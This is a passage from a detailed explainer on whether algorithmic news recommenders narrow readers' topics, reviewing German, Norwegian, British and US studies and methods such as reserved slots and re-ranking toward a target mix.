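A wrong label also distorts the reader's history. Suppose the reader has opened two labour stories, one of them the report on the hospital strike, and labour accounts for 2% of everyone's clicks. With correct labels, labour's score is 0.044. If the classifier files the strike report under health, labour's score falls by nearly half, to 0.024, and health's rises by a third, from 0.06 to 0.08. The reader may then get a story about vaccines, ignore it, and never see the next report on the pay dispute. A wrong label on a sport story would hardly matter, because the reader has opened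 19 others.

This example assumes that labour's popularity among other readers stays the same. If the classifier misfiled half of all labour stories, labour's share of all readers' clicks would fall to about 1%. The reader's own share would also halve, so their relative interest would still be 2.5. But the last step multiplies by current popularity, which would halve too, so the score would be 0.022. Comparing a reader with the crowd therefore doesn't protect a topic that the classifier often misses.

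### One slot on a German home page

The German publisher had more than 20 million visitors a month and no paywall, and earned most of its revenue from advertising. From December 2017 to May 2018, its software randomly showed one of two versions of the home page on each visit, so the same person could see both at different times. In one version, an editor chose the order of the articles. In the other, the first three articles stayed where the editor had put them, and an algorithm based on the Google News method filled the fourth slot from about 80 articles that editors had already put on the page. The algorithm picked the category with the highest score and moved up an article from that category, typically by ten places.

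#### Clicks

Across all 154.6 million visits, the algorithm's choices got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor's. When Claussen and colleagues compared each reader's visits to one version with the same reader's visits to the other, the algorithm's choices got about 4% more clicks. That comparison excludes people who visited only once, for whom the algorithm could use only the general popularity of each category.

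The average also combines very different results for new and frequent visitors. The editor did better with people who had visited up to three times. The algorithm moved ahead at about five visits, and at 50 it got 18.5% more clicks than the editor. After that, the gain levelled off. With little personal history available, the algorithm did about as well as the editor for people with typical reading habits but worse for people with unusual ones.

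A programming mistake accidentally tested how quickly a reader's profile becomes outdated. For the first six days of January 2018, the algorithm couldn't load new personal data and relied on clicks from December. During that time, its choices got 11% fewer clicks than the editor's. A profile less than a week old should have worked almost as well as a fresh one if readers had fixed interests, so they presumably follow particular stories for a few days and then move on.

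The editor also did better on days when interest in a subject suddenly jumped. For instance, the algorithm lost its small advantage in clicks on sport stories on days during the Winter Olympics when German gold medals caused a surge of interest. This may be partly because the algorithm updated its scores only once a day.

Claussen and colleagues estimate that if the 4% gain applied to the whole site, it would bring in about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, more than the roughly $7,200 cost of a data scientist's salary and benefits. But the experiment didn't test a fully automated home page, and personalising 80 places might not produce the same gain as personalising one.

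#### Concentration

To measure diversity, the researchers calculated the HHI of each reader's clicks across broad categories such as politics, sport and finance. They calculated it separately for the two versions, counting only clicks in the fourth slot. The HHI was 0.052 higher with the algorithm, which they reported as a 6% increase. Readers who had narrow habits before the experiment narrowed more than others.

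The average HHI was about 0.75, which would be very high for a person's whole news diet. This is partly because people rarely clicked on the fourth slot, which got about 28 clicks per 1,000 visits. Someone who clicked on it once has an HHI of 1, whatever the article was about. The small number of clicks probably doesn't explain the difference between the versions, though, because returning readers clicked slightly more often on the algorithm's choices, and extra clicks tend to lower the HHI.

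The effect on a reader's overall news consumption must have been much smaller, because the fourth slot supplied only about 3% of the site's clicks. A reader with 100 clicks, 30 on sport and ten on each of seven other categories, has an HHI of 0.16. Even if the algorithm shifted three clicks from other categories to sport, the HHI would rise only to about 0.17. Clicks elsewhere on the page could have changed too, but the researchers report concentration only for the fourth slot.

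The algorithm narrowed what people read, but it moved them towards politics rather than lighter news. On ordinary days in January 2018, it added almost nine clicks on political stories per 1,000 visits. Over the whole experiment, it added only about one click of any kind per 1,000 visits, so politics must have gained largely at the expense of other subjects. A system that always picks the top category will tend to favour popular ones, because a big category can rank first with less personal interest from the reader, and politics was one of this publisher's main subjects. A reader with a moderate interest in labour news might never have seen any in that slot.

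#### Did the algorithm change people's tastes?

The difference in HHI grew as people visited more often. Claussen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the algorithm drives people into a "rabbit hole" by reinforcing their preferences. The experiment shows that the algorithm caused the extra concentration, since the version each person saw was assigned at random on each visit, but it is much weaker evidence that the algorithm reinforced their preferences.

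The same pattern would appear if readers' tastes never changed. In the earlier example, sport's lead over health grows from 7.5 after 40 clicks to 9.6 after 400, even if the reader keeps opening sport and health in the same proportions. With a longer history, the algorithm gets better at finding the reader's favourite category and shows it more consistently. Clicks in the slot then become more concentrated because the articles shown there are less varied.

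The experiment's data could help separate these explanations. By chance, some people got the algorithm's version on more of their visits than others. If the algorithm changed their tastes, their clicks on the editor's version should also have become narrower. Claussen and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their design also weakens any feedback loop, because clicks from both versions went into the same personal history. The clicks of someone who always got the algorithm's version might have narrowed more.

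#### The published version

These diversity figures come from a working paper dated January 2021. A later version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), appeared in *Management Science*, and its abstract doesn't mention diversity. The abstract concentrates on when editors or algorithms get more clicks, and estimates that the best combination of the two could increase clicks by up to 13%. The journal version also omits most of the works on filter bubbles and the diversity of people's reading that the working paper cited. The authors may have cut the diversity analysis to make room for a new theoretical model, or reviewers may have found it less convincing than the results on clicks. Either way, the 6% figure is best treated as a working-paper result.

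The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one algorithm. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), they think their findings may apply only to news outlets that rely on advertising.

### A little personalisation in Norway

*Aftenposten*, Norway's largest national printed newspaper, has a different business, with about 175,000 online subscribers, and a more cautious system. Its editors choose the first four articles on the front page and three or four more further down. Software fills up to 90% of the page from a pool that editors have selected. Before the experiment, every reader got the same ranking, which combined an article's popularity (50%), its recency and importance (25%), and how often people who saw it on the front page clicked on it (25%).

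Holzleitner and colleagues tested a version in which a personal score made up 20% of the total and the other three parts shrank to 40%, 20% and 20%. To calculate the personal score, a program looks for patterns in which subscribers opened which articles over the previous 21 days, then estimates how relevant each article is to each reader. The score doesn't depend on topic labels, so a misfiled strike report could still reach people who had opened similar reports.

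An invented example shows how limited this personalisation is. The strike report scores 40 out of 100 for popularity, 70 for recency and 50 for past performance, which gives it 50 points under the old system. The new total is 58 for a reader with a personal score of 90 and 42 for a reader with a personal score of 10. The report moves up or down the ranking, but a very popular story will still be near the top for everyone.

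The test ran for 34 days from 30 November 2023 and included about 58,000 subscribers using phones. Half got the old ranking and half the new one, and each person stayed in the same group throughout.

| | Old ranking | 20% personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Articles seen per reader over the test | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Different articles shown to the group per day | 142 | 245 |
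| Share of clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Gini index of articles seen, by section | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gini index of clicks, by section | 0.552 | 0.542 |

The *Gini index* measures how unevenly something is distributed. It would be 0 if every section got the same number of views, and it approaches 1 as one section gets nearly all of them. The index fell for both views and clicks, so both were spread more evenly across sections in the personalised group. The fall for clicks was less than a third of the fall for views. These figures cover only articles that the software placed and that at least one person opened.

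The researchers conclude that personalisation made exposure and reading more diverse and could leave subscribers better informed. The figures support the claim about diversity for the group as a whole, but not for individual readers. The Gini index, like any score for a whole audience, can fall because different people see different subjects, even if each person's mix gets narrower.

The same caution applies to the number of different articles. Together, members of the personalised group saw 245 a day instead of 142 because different people saw different articles, but the average member saw fewer articles over the month.

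The result is also hard to interpret because several of the biggest sections, including commentary, debate and the weekly magazine, are types of article or parts of the newspaper and could cover any subject. When the magazine gained views, the spread across sections changed even if its articles were about the same subjects as the rest of the paper. Among the most-viewed sections, news about Oslo fell from third place to eighth, and politics dropped out of the top ten while football entered it. Editors might not welcome these changes, and they would miss them if they looked only at the Gini index. Political stories may also appear in the sections for Norway and the world, so the drop in the politics section doesn't prove that people saw less politics.

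Three of the six authors work for Schibsted, *Aftenposten*'s owner, and the newspaper adopted the system after the test. But the article gives unusual detail about both what people saw and what they clicked, so readers can spot these problems.

### A simulation and other field tests

Researchers can use a simulation to compare several recommenders on the same articles, which a publisher would hesitate to do on its live home page. In *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018) generated recommendations from the articles and readers of a Dutch broadsheet newspaper. They found that the recommendations were about as diverse as human editors' choices, and that using people's reading histories could substantially increase the number and spread of topics in a set of recommendations.

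The second finding, which may seem surprising after the German experiment, probably arises because a reading history usually covers several subjects. After a report on a hospital strike, a recommender that looks only for articles similar to the one on screen might suggest three more reports on hospital strikes, while one that uses the reader's history could add an article about football and another about interest rates.

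The simulation doesn't test the feedback loop, because nobody responded to the simulated recommendations and there were no new clicks to change the next set. Möller and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that personalised recommendations don't have to be narrower than an editor's at first, but little evidence about what happens after months of use.

Other live tests have found more variety, though they tested very different systems. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2018 test in which a commercial news app used a program that learns by trial and error and occasionally tries unfamiliar articles. Over a month, people clicked more often and read more diverse articles. In a ten-day test with about 1,100 readers at a Dutch financial newspaper in 2019, a version of the recommender that gave more weight to recent articles produced more diverse recommendations without a significant loss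 of accuracy. Both systems were deliberately steered towards something other than the reader's past favourites, so their results don't contradict the German one.

Newer work is moving towards recommenders that use large language models. In a test on Huawei's news and music services, researchers used a language model's general knowledge and its reasoning about people's preferences to improve an existing recommender. Holzleitner and colleagues report a 7% improvement in recall, the share of relevant items that the system finds. Recall measures accuracy, and a recommender could improve it by finding more football stories for a football fan, without recommending a wider range of topics. Most tests on large platforms focus on how often people click, so the companies with the most readers have published relatively little about topic diversity.

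### Why the results differ

The three main studies reached different conclusions about different things.

| | Claussen and colleagues | Holzleitner and colleagues | Möller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Picks the reader's top category | 20% personal score, without topic labels | Several simulated recommenders |
| Compared with | A human editor | A ranking based mainly on popularity and recency | Human editors |
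| Available articles | About 80 on the home page | A pool chosen by editors | One newspaper's articles |
| Measured | Each reader's clicks in one slot | Views and clicks of the whole group | Sets of recommendations |
| Duration | Over 20 weeks | 34 days | No live test |
| Result | Narrower | Slightly broader | About as diverse as editors' choices |

The results probably differ largely because the recommenders were compared with different systems. An editor filling the fourth slot is likely to consider what is already in the first three and vary the subject. *Aftenposten*'s old ranking gave half its weight to popularity. Articles near the top get more clicks, which raise their popularity scores and keep them there. Almost any personal element would spread attention more widely than that. The same recommender could therefore appear less diverse than an editor's selection but more diverse than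 a popularity ranking. A publisher that already ranks by popularity has less reason to worry about the German result than one whose editors arrange the page by hand.

The German researchers calculated concentration for each reader, whereas the Norwegian figures combine all readers. These measures can move in opposite directions in the same experiment. Claussen and colleagues cite a two-week test at an online shop in which recommendations led individual customers to buy a wider range of products but concentrated total sales on fewer products. The reverse may have happened at *Aftenposten*, with a broader mix across the group but a narrower one for some readers, though its published figures can't show this.

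Both the German and Dutch studies used editors as the comparison, so their results could differ because of the number of slots to fill. A rule that always picks the top category for a single slot leaves out a reader's second and third interests, however strong they are, while a set of several recommendations has room for them. The German algorithm might have looked quite diverse if it had filled five slots with the reader's five highest-scoring categories.

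Both live tests also limited what the software could do. Editors had chosen the 80 articles on the German home page, and *Aftenposten*'s rules required a minimum number of certain types, such as opinion pieces. If only four of 80 articles are about football, even a perfect recommender soon runs out of football articles, whereas an aggregator with thousands of new articles a day can keep recommending one subject indefinitely. The German result may therefore understate how far the same method could narrow an aggregator's feed, although today's aggregators may use different methods.

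The length of the tests is a weaker explanation. Five months gives a feedback loop more time to develop than 34 days, but *Aftenposten* tested only established subscribers. Their past clicks were available from the start, so any immediate narrowing should have appeared within the month. In the German experiment, the number of visits mattered, and a person who checks the news twice a day reaches 50 visits in under four weeks.

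Schibsted could settle part of the disagreement with its existing records. It could calculate how evenly each subscriber's views were spread across sections, compare equal numbers of views from the two groups, and see whether individual readers got a broader mix or only the group as a whole did. To measure the mix of topics rather than sections, it would first have to label the commentary, debate and magazine articles by subject.

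## Whether readers and publishers end up with fewer topics

Most people get news from several places, so an algorithm that narrows the range of topics in one slot on one home page may barely change the mix of subjects they read in a month. Studies of whole news diets and whole markets cover much more, but it is hard to separate the effects of automated sorting in them from those of other changes happening at the same time.

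### A month of news reading in the UK

For its 2025 study, Ofcom bought browsing records for 8,592 people aged 15 and over, covering 15 September to 15 October 2021. It kept only their visits to 23 news outlets, where they opened about 58,000 different articles. The study analysed headlines, partly because paywalls cut off some of the full texts.

A language model turned each headline into a *sentence embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for headlines with similar meanings. In one example, on a scale where 1 means identical, a headline about rising fuel prices scored 0.21 for similarity to one about low-traffic neighbourhoods and 0.02 to one about a Russian advance on Kharkiv. The researchers compressed each list to five numbers. A clustering program then found 106 groups of at least 50 similar headlines and set aside the headlines that fitted none.

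These topics are much narrower than most category labels. The largest, with 2,606 articles, was about the reality show *Married at First Sight*. Others covered the petrol shortage and the murder of Sarah Everard. Someone with a low score may therefore have followed a few stories closely rather than missed a whole field such as health.

The researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the reading of each of the 3,807 people who had opened at least ten articles. To work out how people reached the news, they checked what each person had opened shortly before an article. The table shows the predicted scores for someone who used only one route, on a scale from 0 for the lowest score in the sample to 1 for the highest.

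| Route to the news | Share of reading sessions | Topic diversity | Outlet diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet's home page | 43.3% | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Social media | 5.5% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Search engine | 6.7% | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Aggregator | 0.5% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Other, such as links in emails | 44.0% | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The topic score for aggregators is too uncertain to distinguish from the score for home pages. Few people rely on a single route, so the differences between real readers are smaller than the table suggests. Someone who got a fifth more of their sessions from social media, and a fifth fewer from home pages, would have a predicted topic score only 0.04 lower. Together, the routes account for 18% of the variation in topic diversity between people.

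The researchers changed the number of topics and the rules for identifying routes, and heavier social media use still went with lower topic diversity every time. They also measured diversity without using topics, by taking the average distance between the embeddings of the headlines a person had read. Social media, search and aggregators all scored lower than home pages on this measure.

Entropy tends to be lower for people who open fewer articles, and the main regression doesn't adjust for how much people read. If people who visit home pages also read more, they would score higher for that reason alone. The earlier check based on the average distance between headlines also helps here, because that average doesn't automatically rise with the number of articles. The lower diversity is therefore unlikely to be purely a side effect of reading less.

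#### Feeds, searches and the BBC

The study is much weaker evidence that ranking systems cause the narrowing. The gap is biggest for search engines, where readers type in the subject themselves. Visits from links in emails and on other websites have almost the same topic score as visits from social media, although most of them presumably don't involve a personalised feed. Some of those visits may have started in a social media app, because Ofcom counted a visit as social only if the person opened the article within five minutes. Even so, the pattern could arise without any feed narrowing people's reading, because home pages broaden it by showing a hospital strike beside football and the weather, while a link leads to one article.

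The BBC also complicates the comparison, because more than 70% of reading sessions on its site began at its home page, compared with about 10% at the *Independent* and the *Mirror*. People who went directly to the news were therefore often BBC readers. In a separate regression, the predicted topic score rose from 0.50 for someone who read nothing from the public service broadcasters (the BBC, ITV and Channel 4) to 0.61 for someone who read nothing else. The researchers didn't include both broadcasters and how people reached the news in the same regression, so the higher scores could be due to the BBC's range of stories, its home page or the kind of people who choose it. They acknowledge that people with narrow interests may not visit home pages.

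The records leave out what feeds showed people and anything they read inside an app. The choice of 23 outlets also excludes specialist sites. *What is news?* (2024), a study of people's digital records, found that focusing on general-interest newsrooms distorts research on news diversity. A farmer who reads about crops on a trade site and politics on the BBC would seem to read only about politics.

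### When one person changes habits

The UK study has only one score per person, so it can compare heavy users of intermediaries with light users but can't show what happens when someone's habits change. Jürgens and Stark examined this with a panel of German news readers in *Mapping exposure diversity* (2022). According to Ofcom's *Online intermediaries and the diversity of news content* (2024), an earlier version of the UK study, they found that the readers' news covered more topics when they used intermediaries more often than usual, but that people who generally used search engines and certain social media a lot had less diverse news than people who used them less.

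Both results can be true at once, as an example with two invented readers shows.

| Reader | Month | Visits through intermediaries | Topics read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | March | 5 | 12 |
| Anna | April | 10 | 14 |
| Ben | March | 40 | 5 |
| Ben | April | 45 | 6 |

Anna and Ben each read about more topics in the month when they used intermediaries more. But Ben, the heavier user, read about fewer topics than Anna in both months. A researcher with only the March figures would find that heavier use goes with fewer topics. The UK study compares users with one another in this way, and the two studies agree on that comparison.

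*The Impact of Intermediaries on Audience Fragmentation*, the final summary of the German research project, reports that regular, intense use of intermediaries went with less diverse news, and intermittent use with more. The researchers suggest that the difference depends on how deliberately people use the services. Searching for news of a football club, for example, is more deliberate than occasionally following a friend's link. They also found that most of the large German outlets shared much of their audience, but that many people had only weak links to this mainstream. Heavy reliance on intermediaries would matter most for these people, because they have less other news to make up for a narrow feed.

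Following the same person over time rules out explanations based on fixed differences between people, such as education or a lifelong interest in politics. It doesn't rule out events such as an election, which could lead someone to search more and read about more subjects in the same week even if searching itself had no effect.

The amount people read may also explain part of the German result. *Post Post-Broadcast Democracy?* (Stier et al., 2022) tracked people's browsing in several countries and found that intermediaries increased their exposure to news. Anna will probably come across another topic or two if her five extra visits add to her usual reading, but she may not if they replace five visits to a home page. The UK study concerns replacement, because it measures each route's share of a person's sessions. The German comparison, as Ofcom describes it, concerns how often people use intermediaries.

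*How social network sites and other online intermediaries increase exposure to news* similarly analysed two large sets of browsing records and found that intermediaries made people's news diets more varied. But Ofcom lists it among the studies that count outlets, so it doesn't contradict the UK finding about topics.

### What Norwegian editors post

A reader's mix of topics also depends on what publishers offer on each platform. In *Nyhetsmangfold i plattformenes tid*, a report funded by the Norwegian Media Authority, Steensen, Olsen and colleagues (2025) compared about 225,000 articles that 22 Norwegian outlets published in 2023 with the outlets' posts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The researchers used topic modelling to identify 28 topics, which they sorted into 12 broader groups. The table gives the shares for eight of these groups.

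| Subject | Own sites | Facebook | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 16.7% | 10.9% | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| Politics | 15.6% | 17.8% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Local development | 13.8% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 4.0% |
| Business and economy | 11.9% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| People and lifestyle | 10.3% | 14.5% | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| Culture | 6.6% | 8.8% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Crime | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 13.6% |
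| War and conflict | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 9.3% |

The same team published two journal articles from this project. Steensen, Kalsnes and colleagues (2026) conclude in *News Diversity Across Platforms* that outlets' social media posts cover a less diverse mix of topics than their own sites. *Flattening the news* (2026) examines the loss of diversity among national, regional, local and specialist outlets. According to the 2025 report, TikTok had the narrowest mix of topics, and different kinds of outlet became more alike on Instagram.

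The published shares support this conclusion only if the topics are narrow. With all 28 topics, the effective number of categories is about 25 on the outlets' own sites, 23 on Facebook, 17 on Instagram and 16 on TikTok. With the 12 broader groups, it is 8.9, 9.3, 8.0 and 9.6 respectively, which makes TikTok look the most diverse. The order changes because TikTok has a lot of crime and war, each its own group, and very little sport, whose five topics combine into the largest group on the outlets' sites.

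The TikTok figures also come mostly from one newspaper. Only four outlets had usable TikTok accounts, and the researchers could match just 44% of the videos to articles. Of the 861 matched videos, 712 came from the national newspaper *VG*. *VG*'s website has an effective number of about 16 topics, compared with 14 for its TikTok videos. Most of the apparent gap between 25 and 16 therefore exists because the website figures combine 22 outlets, while the TikTok figures mainly cover *VG*.

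*Bergens Tidende*, a regional newspaper, has a similar influence on the figures for websites. More than half of its online output was about company accounts and property sales, and it supplied about nine-tenths of what the 22 outlets published on those topics. It posted little of this on Facebook, where few users would have minded its absence. This explains most of the fall in business news from 11.9% on websites to 6.1% on Facebook.

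The shift towards lifestyle stories on Instagram is stronger evidence that what readers are offered has changed, because it appears at national, regional, local and specialist outlets. "People and lifestyle" made up 26% of Instagram posts at the regional papers.

#### Why the posts differ

Editors and journalists chose these posts, so the figures measure their decisions, not what Facebook or TikTok showed people. In 2023, for example, politics made up a larger share of the outlets' Facebook posts than of their websites. But Meta was deliberately showing people less political content at the time, so readers may have seen much less of it than the outlets posted.

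Steensen and colleagues also interviewed staff at 15 of the outlets in autumn 2024 and spent a week observing two newsrooms. They describe some large newsrooms that adapt their posts to each platform, some that deliberately limit their use of social media, and smaller ones that post often without much of a plan or have largely given up. One newsroom kept a list of words to avoid on particular platforms so that its posts wouldn't be restricted. The newsrooms that adapted most actively still posted some important stories they expected to do badly.

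Automated sorting affects editors indirectly when they adapt to what they think a platform's software rewards or restricts. But some decisions had other causes. One newsroom, for example, stopped posting stories about Sami rights and reindeer herding because they always attracted racist comments. The researchers link such self-censorship to newsrooms' limited capacity to moderate discussions, a problem that a recommender treating all topics equally wouldn't have solved.

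Editors also have a financial reason to post only some of their stories on social media. The Norwegian government's *Strengthen editorial media* reports that global companies earned about three times as much from advertising in Norway in 2023 as the country's newspapers did. The newspapers rely heavily on paying readers, and the Reuters Institute found that 42% of Norwegians had accessed paid news, the highest share in 48 markets. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions can use Instagram to attract new readers and keep its coverage of matches and company accounts for existing subscribers. Publishers in countries where fewer people pay for news may depend more on traffic from platforms and adapt their journalism more to suit them.

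*Mediemangfold i et innholdsperspektiv* (2024), a report by the Norwegian Media Authority (Medietilsynet), found that news outlets' own sites still covered a wide range of topics in 2023. It also found clear differences between outlets, which meant that they complemented one another. The report covers a single year, so it can't show whether the sites became broader or narrower as social media grew.

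### Twenty years of newspapers

de Vries, Vliegenthart and Walgrave (2022), in *Telling a Different Story*, looked for a long-term decline in six million articles from 2000 to 2019. They chose a left-leaning broadsheet, a right-leaning broadsheet and a popular newspaper in each of four countries: Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. They expected the papers to become more alike, for reasons that have little to do with recommenders. With fewer staff and more to produce, journalists rely on the same press releases and news agencies. Owners that buy several newspapers may also share stories between them.

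A program first removed sport, cultural events and weather forecasts. For each remaining article, it then found the most similar article in each of the other two papers that day. It scored each pair from 0 to 1 by comparing how often the two articles used the same words, giving more weight to rare ones. The researchers treated pairs scoring above 0.4 as covering the same topic. They based this cutoff on 400 British and Norwegian pairs judged by hand, and the program's scores matched those judgements fairly well.

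The share of pairs on the same topic fell modestly in Norway, the Netherlands and the UK and hardly changed in Denmark, so the newspapers had, if anything, become slightly more different from one another. Within the UK, however, *The Sun* and *The Daily Telegraph* became more alike, while both moved away from *The Guardian*. The researchers also found that papers covering the same topic did not generally become more alike in tone. Earlier single-country studies found that newspapers had become more alike in Argentina and Switzerland but not in Belgium.

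De Vries and colleagues point out that these results concern differences between newspapers, not the range of subjects within each one. If one newspaper wrote only about crime and another only about politics, the measure would show great diversity, although anyone who read just one of them would get a single subject. Two newspapers that both covered health, labour, education and the economy would score much lower if they chose the same stories each day. Newspapers could therefore have grown further apart while each covered fewer topics.

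Newspapers printing fewer stories could explain part of the trend. Suppose *The Guardian* and *The Daily Telegraph* both cover a hospital strike, and the *Telegraph* then drops its report as it cuts back. The *Guardian* article no longer has a match, so the papers look more diverse, even though *Telegraph* readers have lost a subject.

The researchers' more hopeful explanation is that readers now get breaking news online first, so newspapers compete by offering their own analysis and opinion. If so, digital competition made the newspapers less alike, though the study didn't test this. The study is reasonable evidence against a general convergence of large newspapers up to 2019, but it can't show whether people who came across those newspapers' stories through Google or Facebook saw a narrower selection.

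### Attributing the change to sorting

None of these studies includes the category labels or ranking scores that online intermediaries gave the articles. The British and Norwegian researchers created their own topics from the text, and de Vries and colleagues compared words. If a wrong label kept a strike report out of a feed, the data in these studies would not show it, except perhaps as a missing click.

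Averages can also change even if nobody's reading does. For example, 500 people might get their news from home pages and read about 12 topics a month on average, while another 500 use search engines and average six. If 200 home-page readers who read about only eight topics switch to search engines and still read about eight, the average rises from 12 to 14.7 for home pages and from 6 to 6.6 for search. Both routes would seem to have broadened people's news. Researchers need to follow the same people to avoid this mistake.

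Changes in what publishers cover are even harder to trace to a single cause, because almost every outlet in a country was exposed to the same platforms at about the same time. While search engines and social media grew, newspapers also lost advertising and staff, and owners merged newsrooms. A simple before-and-after comparison of coverage would combine all these effects.

Meta's change to how it ranked political content allows a better comparison, because Meta introduced it at different times in different countries. It announced tests in Sweden in August 2021 but didn't apply the change worldwide until July 2022. Researchers could compare Swedish and Norwegian outlets over those 11 months. If the Swedish outlets cut politics from their Facebook posts but not from their websites, they were probably adapting to the platform. If they also published less politics on their websites, the ranking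 change may have affected what they covered.

The test might not detect a small effect, since Meta may have included too few Swedish users for publishers to notice. Researchers would have to allow for elections, which Norway held in September 2021 and Sweden in September 2022. They would also need an archive of old Facebook posts, because in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool the Norwegian team used to collect them.

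## Keeping coverage broad and editors in control

A publisher can broaden its feed without knowing how much automated sorting narrows people's reading in general. The simplest method is to reserve a place for a neglected topic. It can also limit how much of the feed one topic fills, steer the whole feed towards a chosen mix, or let readers adjust the topics. Where topics are too crude, it can select articles by how they present a subject.

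### Reserved places and limits

Suppose a site has 13 articles and shows ten of them to a reader who likes sport. The recommender predicts how likely the reader is to open each article.

| Category | Predicted chance of a click on each article |
|---|---|
| Sport | 20%, 18%, 16%, 15%, 13%, 12% |
| Politics | 14%, 11%, 10% |
| Health | 11%, 8% |
| Labour | 9%, 7% |

The next table shows which articles the site would pick under four rules. Adding up the chances that a reader clicks each picked article gives the expected number of clicks per visit.

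| Rule | Sport | Politics | Health | Labour | HHI of the list | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chances only | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.40 |
| One place reserved for labour | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| At most four from any category | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.32 |
| Target of 3, 3, 2 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 1.24 |

The reserved place barely reduces expected clicks, because the labour story replaces a politics story that was only slightly more likely to get a click. The full target reduces expected clicks by 11%. The limit of four achieves most of the same reduction in concentration while losing half as many expected clicks.

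The position of the reserved place on the screen matters too. *Nudges for news recommenders* (Mattis, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a news aggregator app in the UK. When the app displayed environmental stories prominently, people were more likely to choose them, engaged with them more and remembered more of what they read. Simplifying the text of the stories had no significant effect. Neither change made people less satisfied. The experiment covered one subject for seven days, so it doesn't show whether people would start to ignore a place that always held environmental news.

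Software that fills a reserved slot needs accurate labels. With the classifier in the earlier audit example, half the stories in a labour slot would be about something else. An editor could check a single slot in seconds, which is a good reason to start with this method.

A limit on each category's share needs less attention from editors, but it doesn't determine which stories replace the ones it removes. If the site had more politics and health stories, the limit of four could leave labour out altogether. The effect also depends on the taxonomy, since splitting sport into football and tennis could let all six sport stories back in. Editors may want to suspend the limit on the day of a World Cup final.

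These rules can also interfere with one another. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe building POPROX, a research service that emails personalised selections of Associated Press (AP) stories to US subscribers. They found that published methods for improving diversity, fairness and bias are hard to combine because they often adjust the same part of a system or pursue conflicting goals. They also point out that newspapers traditionally use sections to provide variety, whereas most recommender research deals with ordering a single list.

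### Re-ranking towards a target mix

A re-ranking program reorders a recommender's list or replaces some of its articles to bring the list closer to a target. Most such programs weigh the target against predicted clicks and don't enforce it strictly. Suppose the editors in the example will give up at most 0.06 expected clicks for each place that moves towards the target. The program replaces the weakest sport story with the better labour story, which loses 0.03 expected clicks, and the next weakest with a second health story, which loses 0.05. It doesn't make the third swap, which would lose 0.08. A limit of 0.10 would allow all three swaps, so choosing the limit is an editorial decision.

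Under the target, labour stories get two of the ten places, or 20%, but only 13% of the expected clicks. Over 1,000 visits, readers would open 400 fewer sport stories, 160 more labour stories and 80 more health stories. The actual loss of clicks could be smaller than predicted, because a reader who has just seen five sport stories may not want a sixth.

#### A five-week trial

Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, tested whether people open the stories that re-ranking adds. In May and June 2025, they randomly divided 120 POPROX readers into three equal groups. For the comparison group, software chose ten stories a day whose topics roughly matched the reader's past clicks. For the other two groups, it also tried to match the balance of domestic and world news in everything AP had published that day. It built each newsletter one story at a time, always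 adding the story that gave the highest score:

score = 0.15 × predicted interest − 0.60 × location gap − 0.25 × topic gap

Each gap is a *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when the newsletter matches its target:

gap = sum over categories of target share × log(target share ÷ newsletter's share)

The three parts of the score use different scales, so the 0.15 doesn't mean that readers' interests had only 15% of the influence.

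Relative to the comparison group, re-ranking alone reduced the location gap by about 97% in the stories people were shown and about 93% in the stories they opened. The original gaps were modest, at 0.06 and 0.10. If AP's output were half domestic and half world news, a gap of 0.10 would mean about 71% of the stories a reader opened were of one kind. A 93% reduction would lower that share to about 56%.

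Readers therefore opened the added stories. Sun and colleagues detected no overall loss of clicks, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest one, and only 67 of the 120 people opened anything. Past interest in a topic predicted clicks more strongly in the re-ranked groups, so people may have accepted more world news mainly when it was about subjects they already liked. The trial is good evidence that re-ranking can change which parts of the world people read about, but Sun and colleagues didn't try to broaden the range of topics.

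For the third group, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the headlines and summaries of many of the added stories to connect them with the reader's interests. This didn't broaden reading any further. Rewrites that mentioned a related story the reader had opened seemed to attract more clicks, but they made up only 10% of the articles and the statistical evidence was weak. In a pilot, the software linked the death of Virginia Giuffre to a change of leadership at the retailer 7-Eleven, presenting both as stories of "determination". The researchers tightened the rules before the trial. A publisher that used this method would show readers software-written headlines that no editor had seen.

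#### Other tests

*Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) compared three ways of diversifying recommendations in a two-week test on a large news platform. One method used a language model to measure how similar the articles' texts were and chose a less repetitive list. It increased the share of recommendations that people clicked on, and people in a follow-up study also found the recommendations more relevant. This is encouraging for publishers that fear losing clicks, though a higher click rate doesn't prove that people opened the unfamiliar articles. The method doesn't use category labels, so the result is little evidence of how well a target based on topics would work.

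Such live tests are unusual. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of methods that match a list to a target mix, identifies only one earlier study that used such a method in a working commercial system. Most researchers test their methods on records of past clicks.

*D-RDW*, a recent example, lets editors require, for instance, that 15 of 20 recommended articles are political and ten have a positive tone, with some articles counting towards both. On records from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, the program met its targets for tone and for mentions of political parties. It predicted clicks about as well as the standard recommenders, but none of them did much better than chance. The test can't show whether anyone would have opened the articles it selected. When too few articles fit the target, the program fills the remaining places at random.

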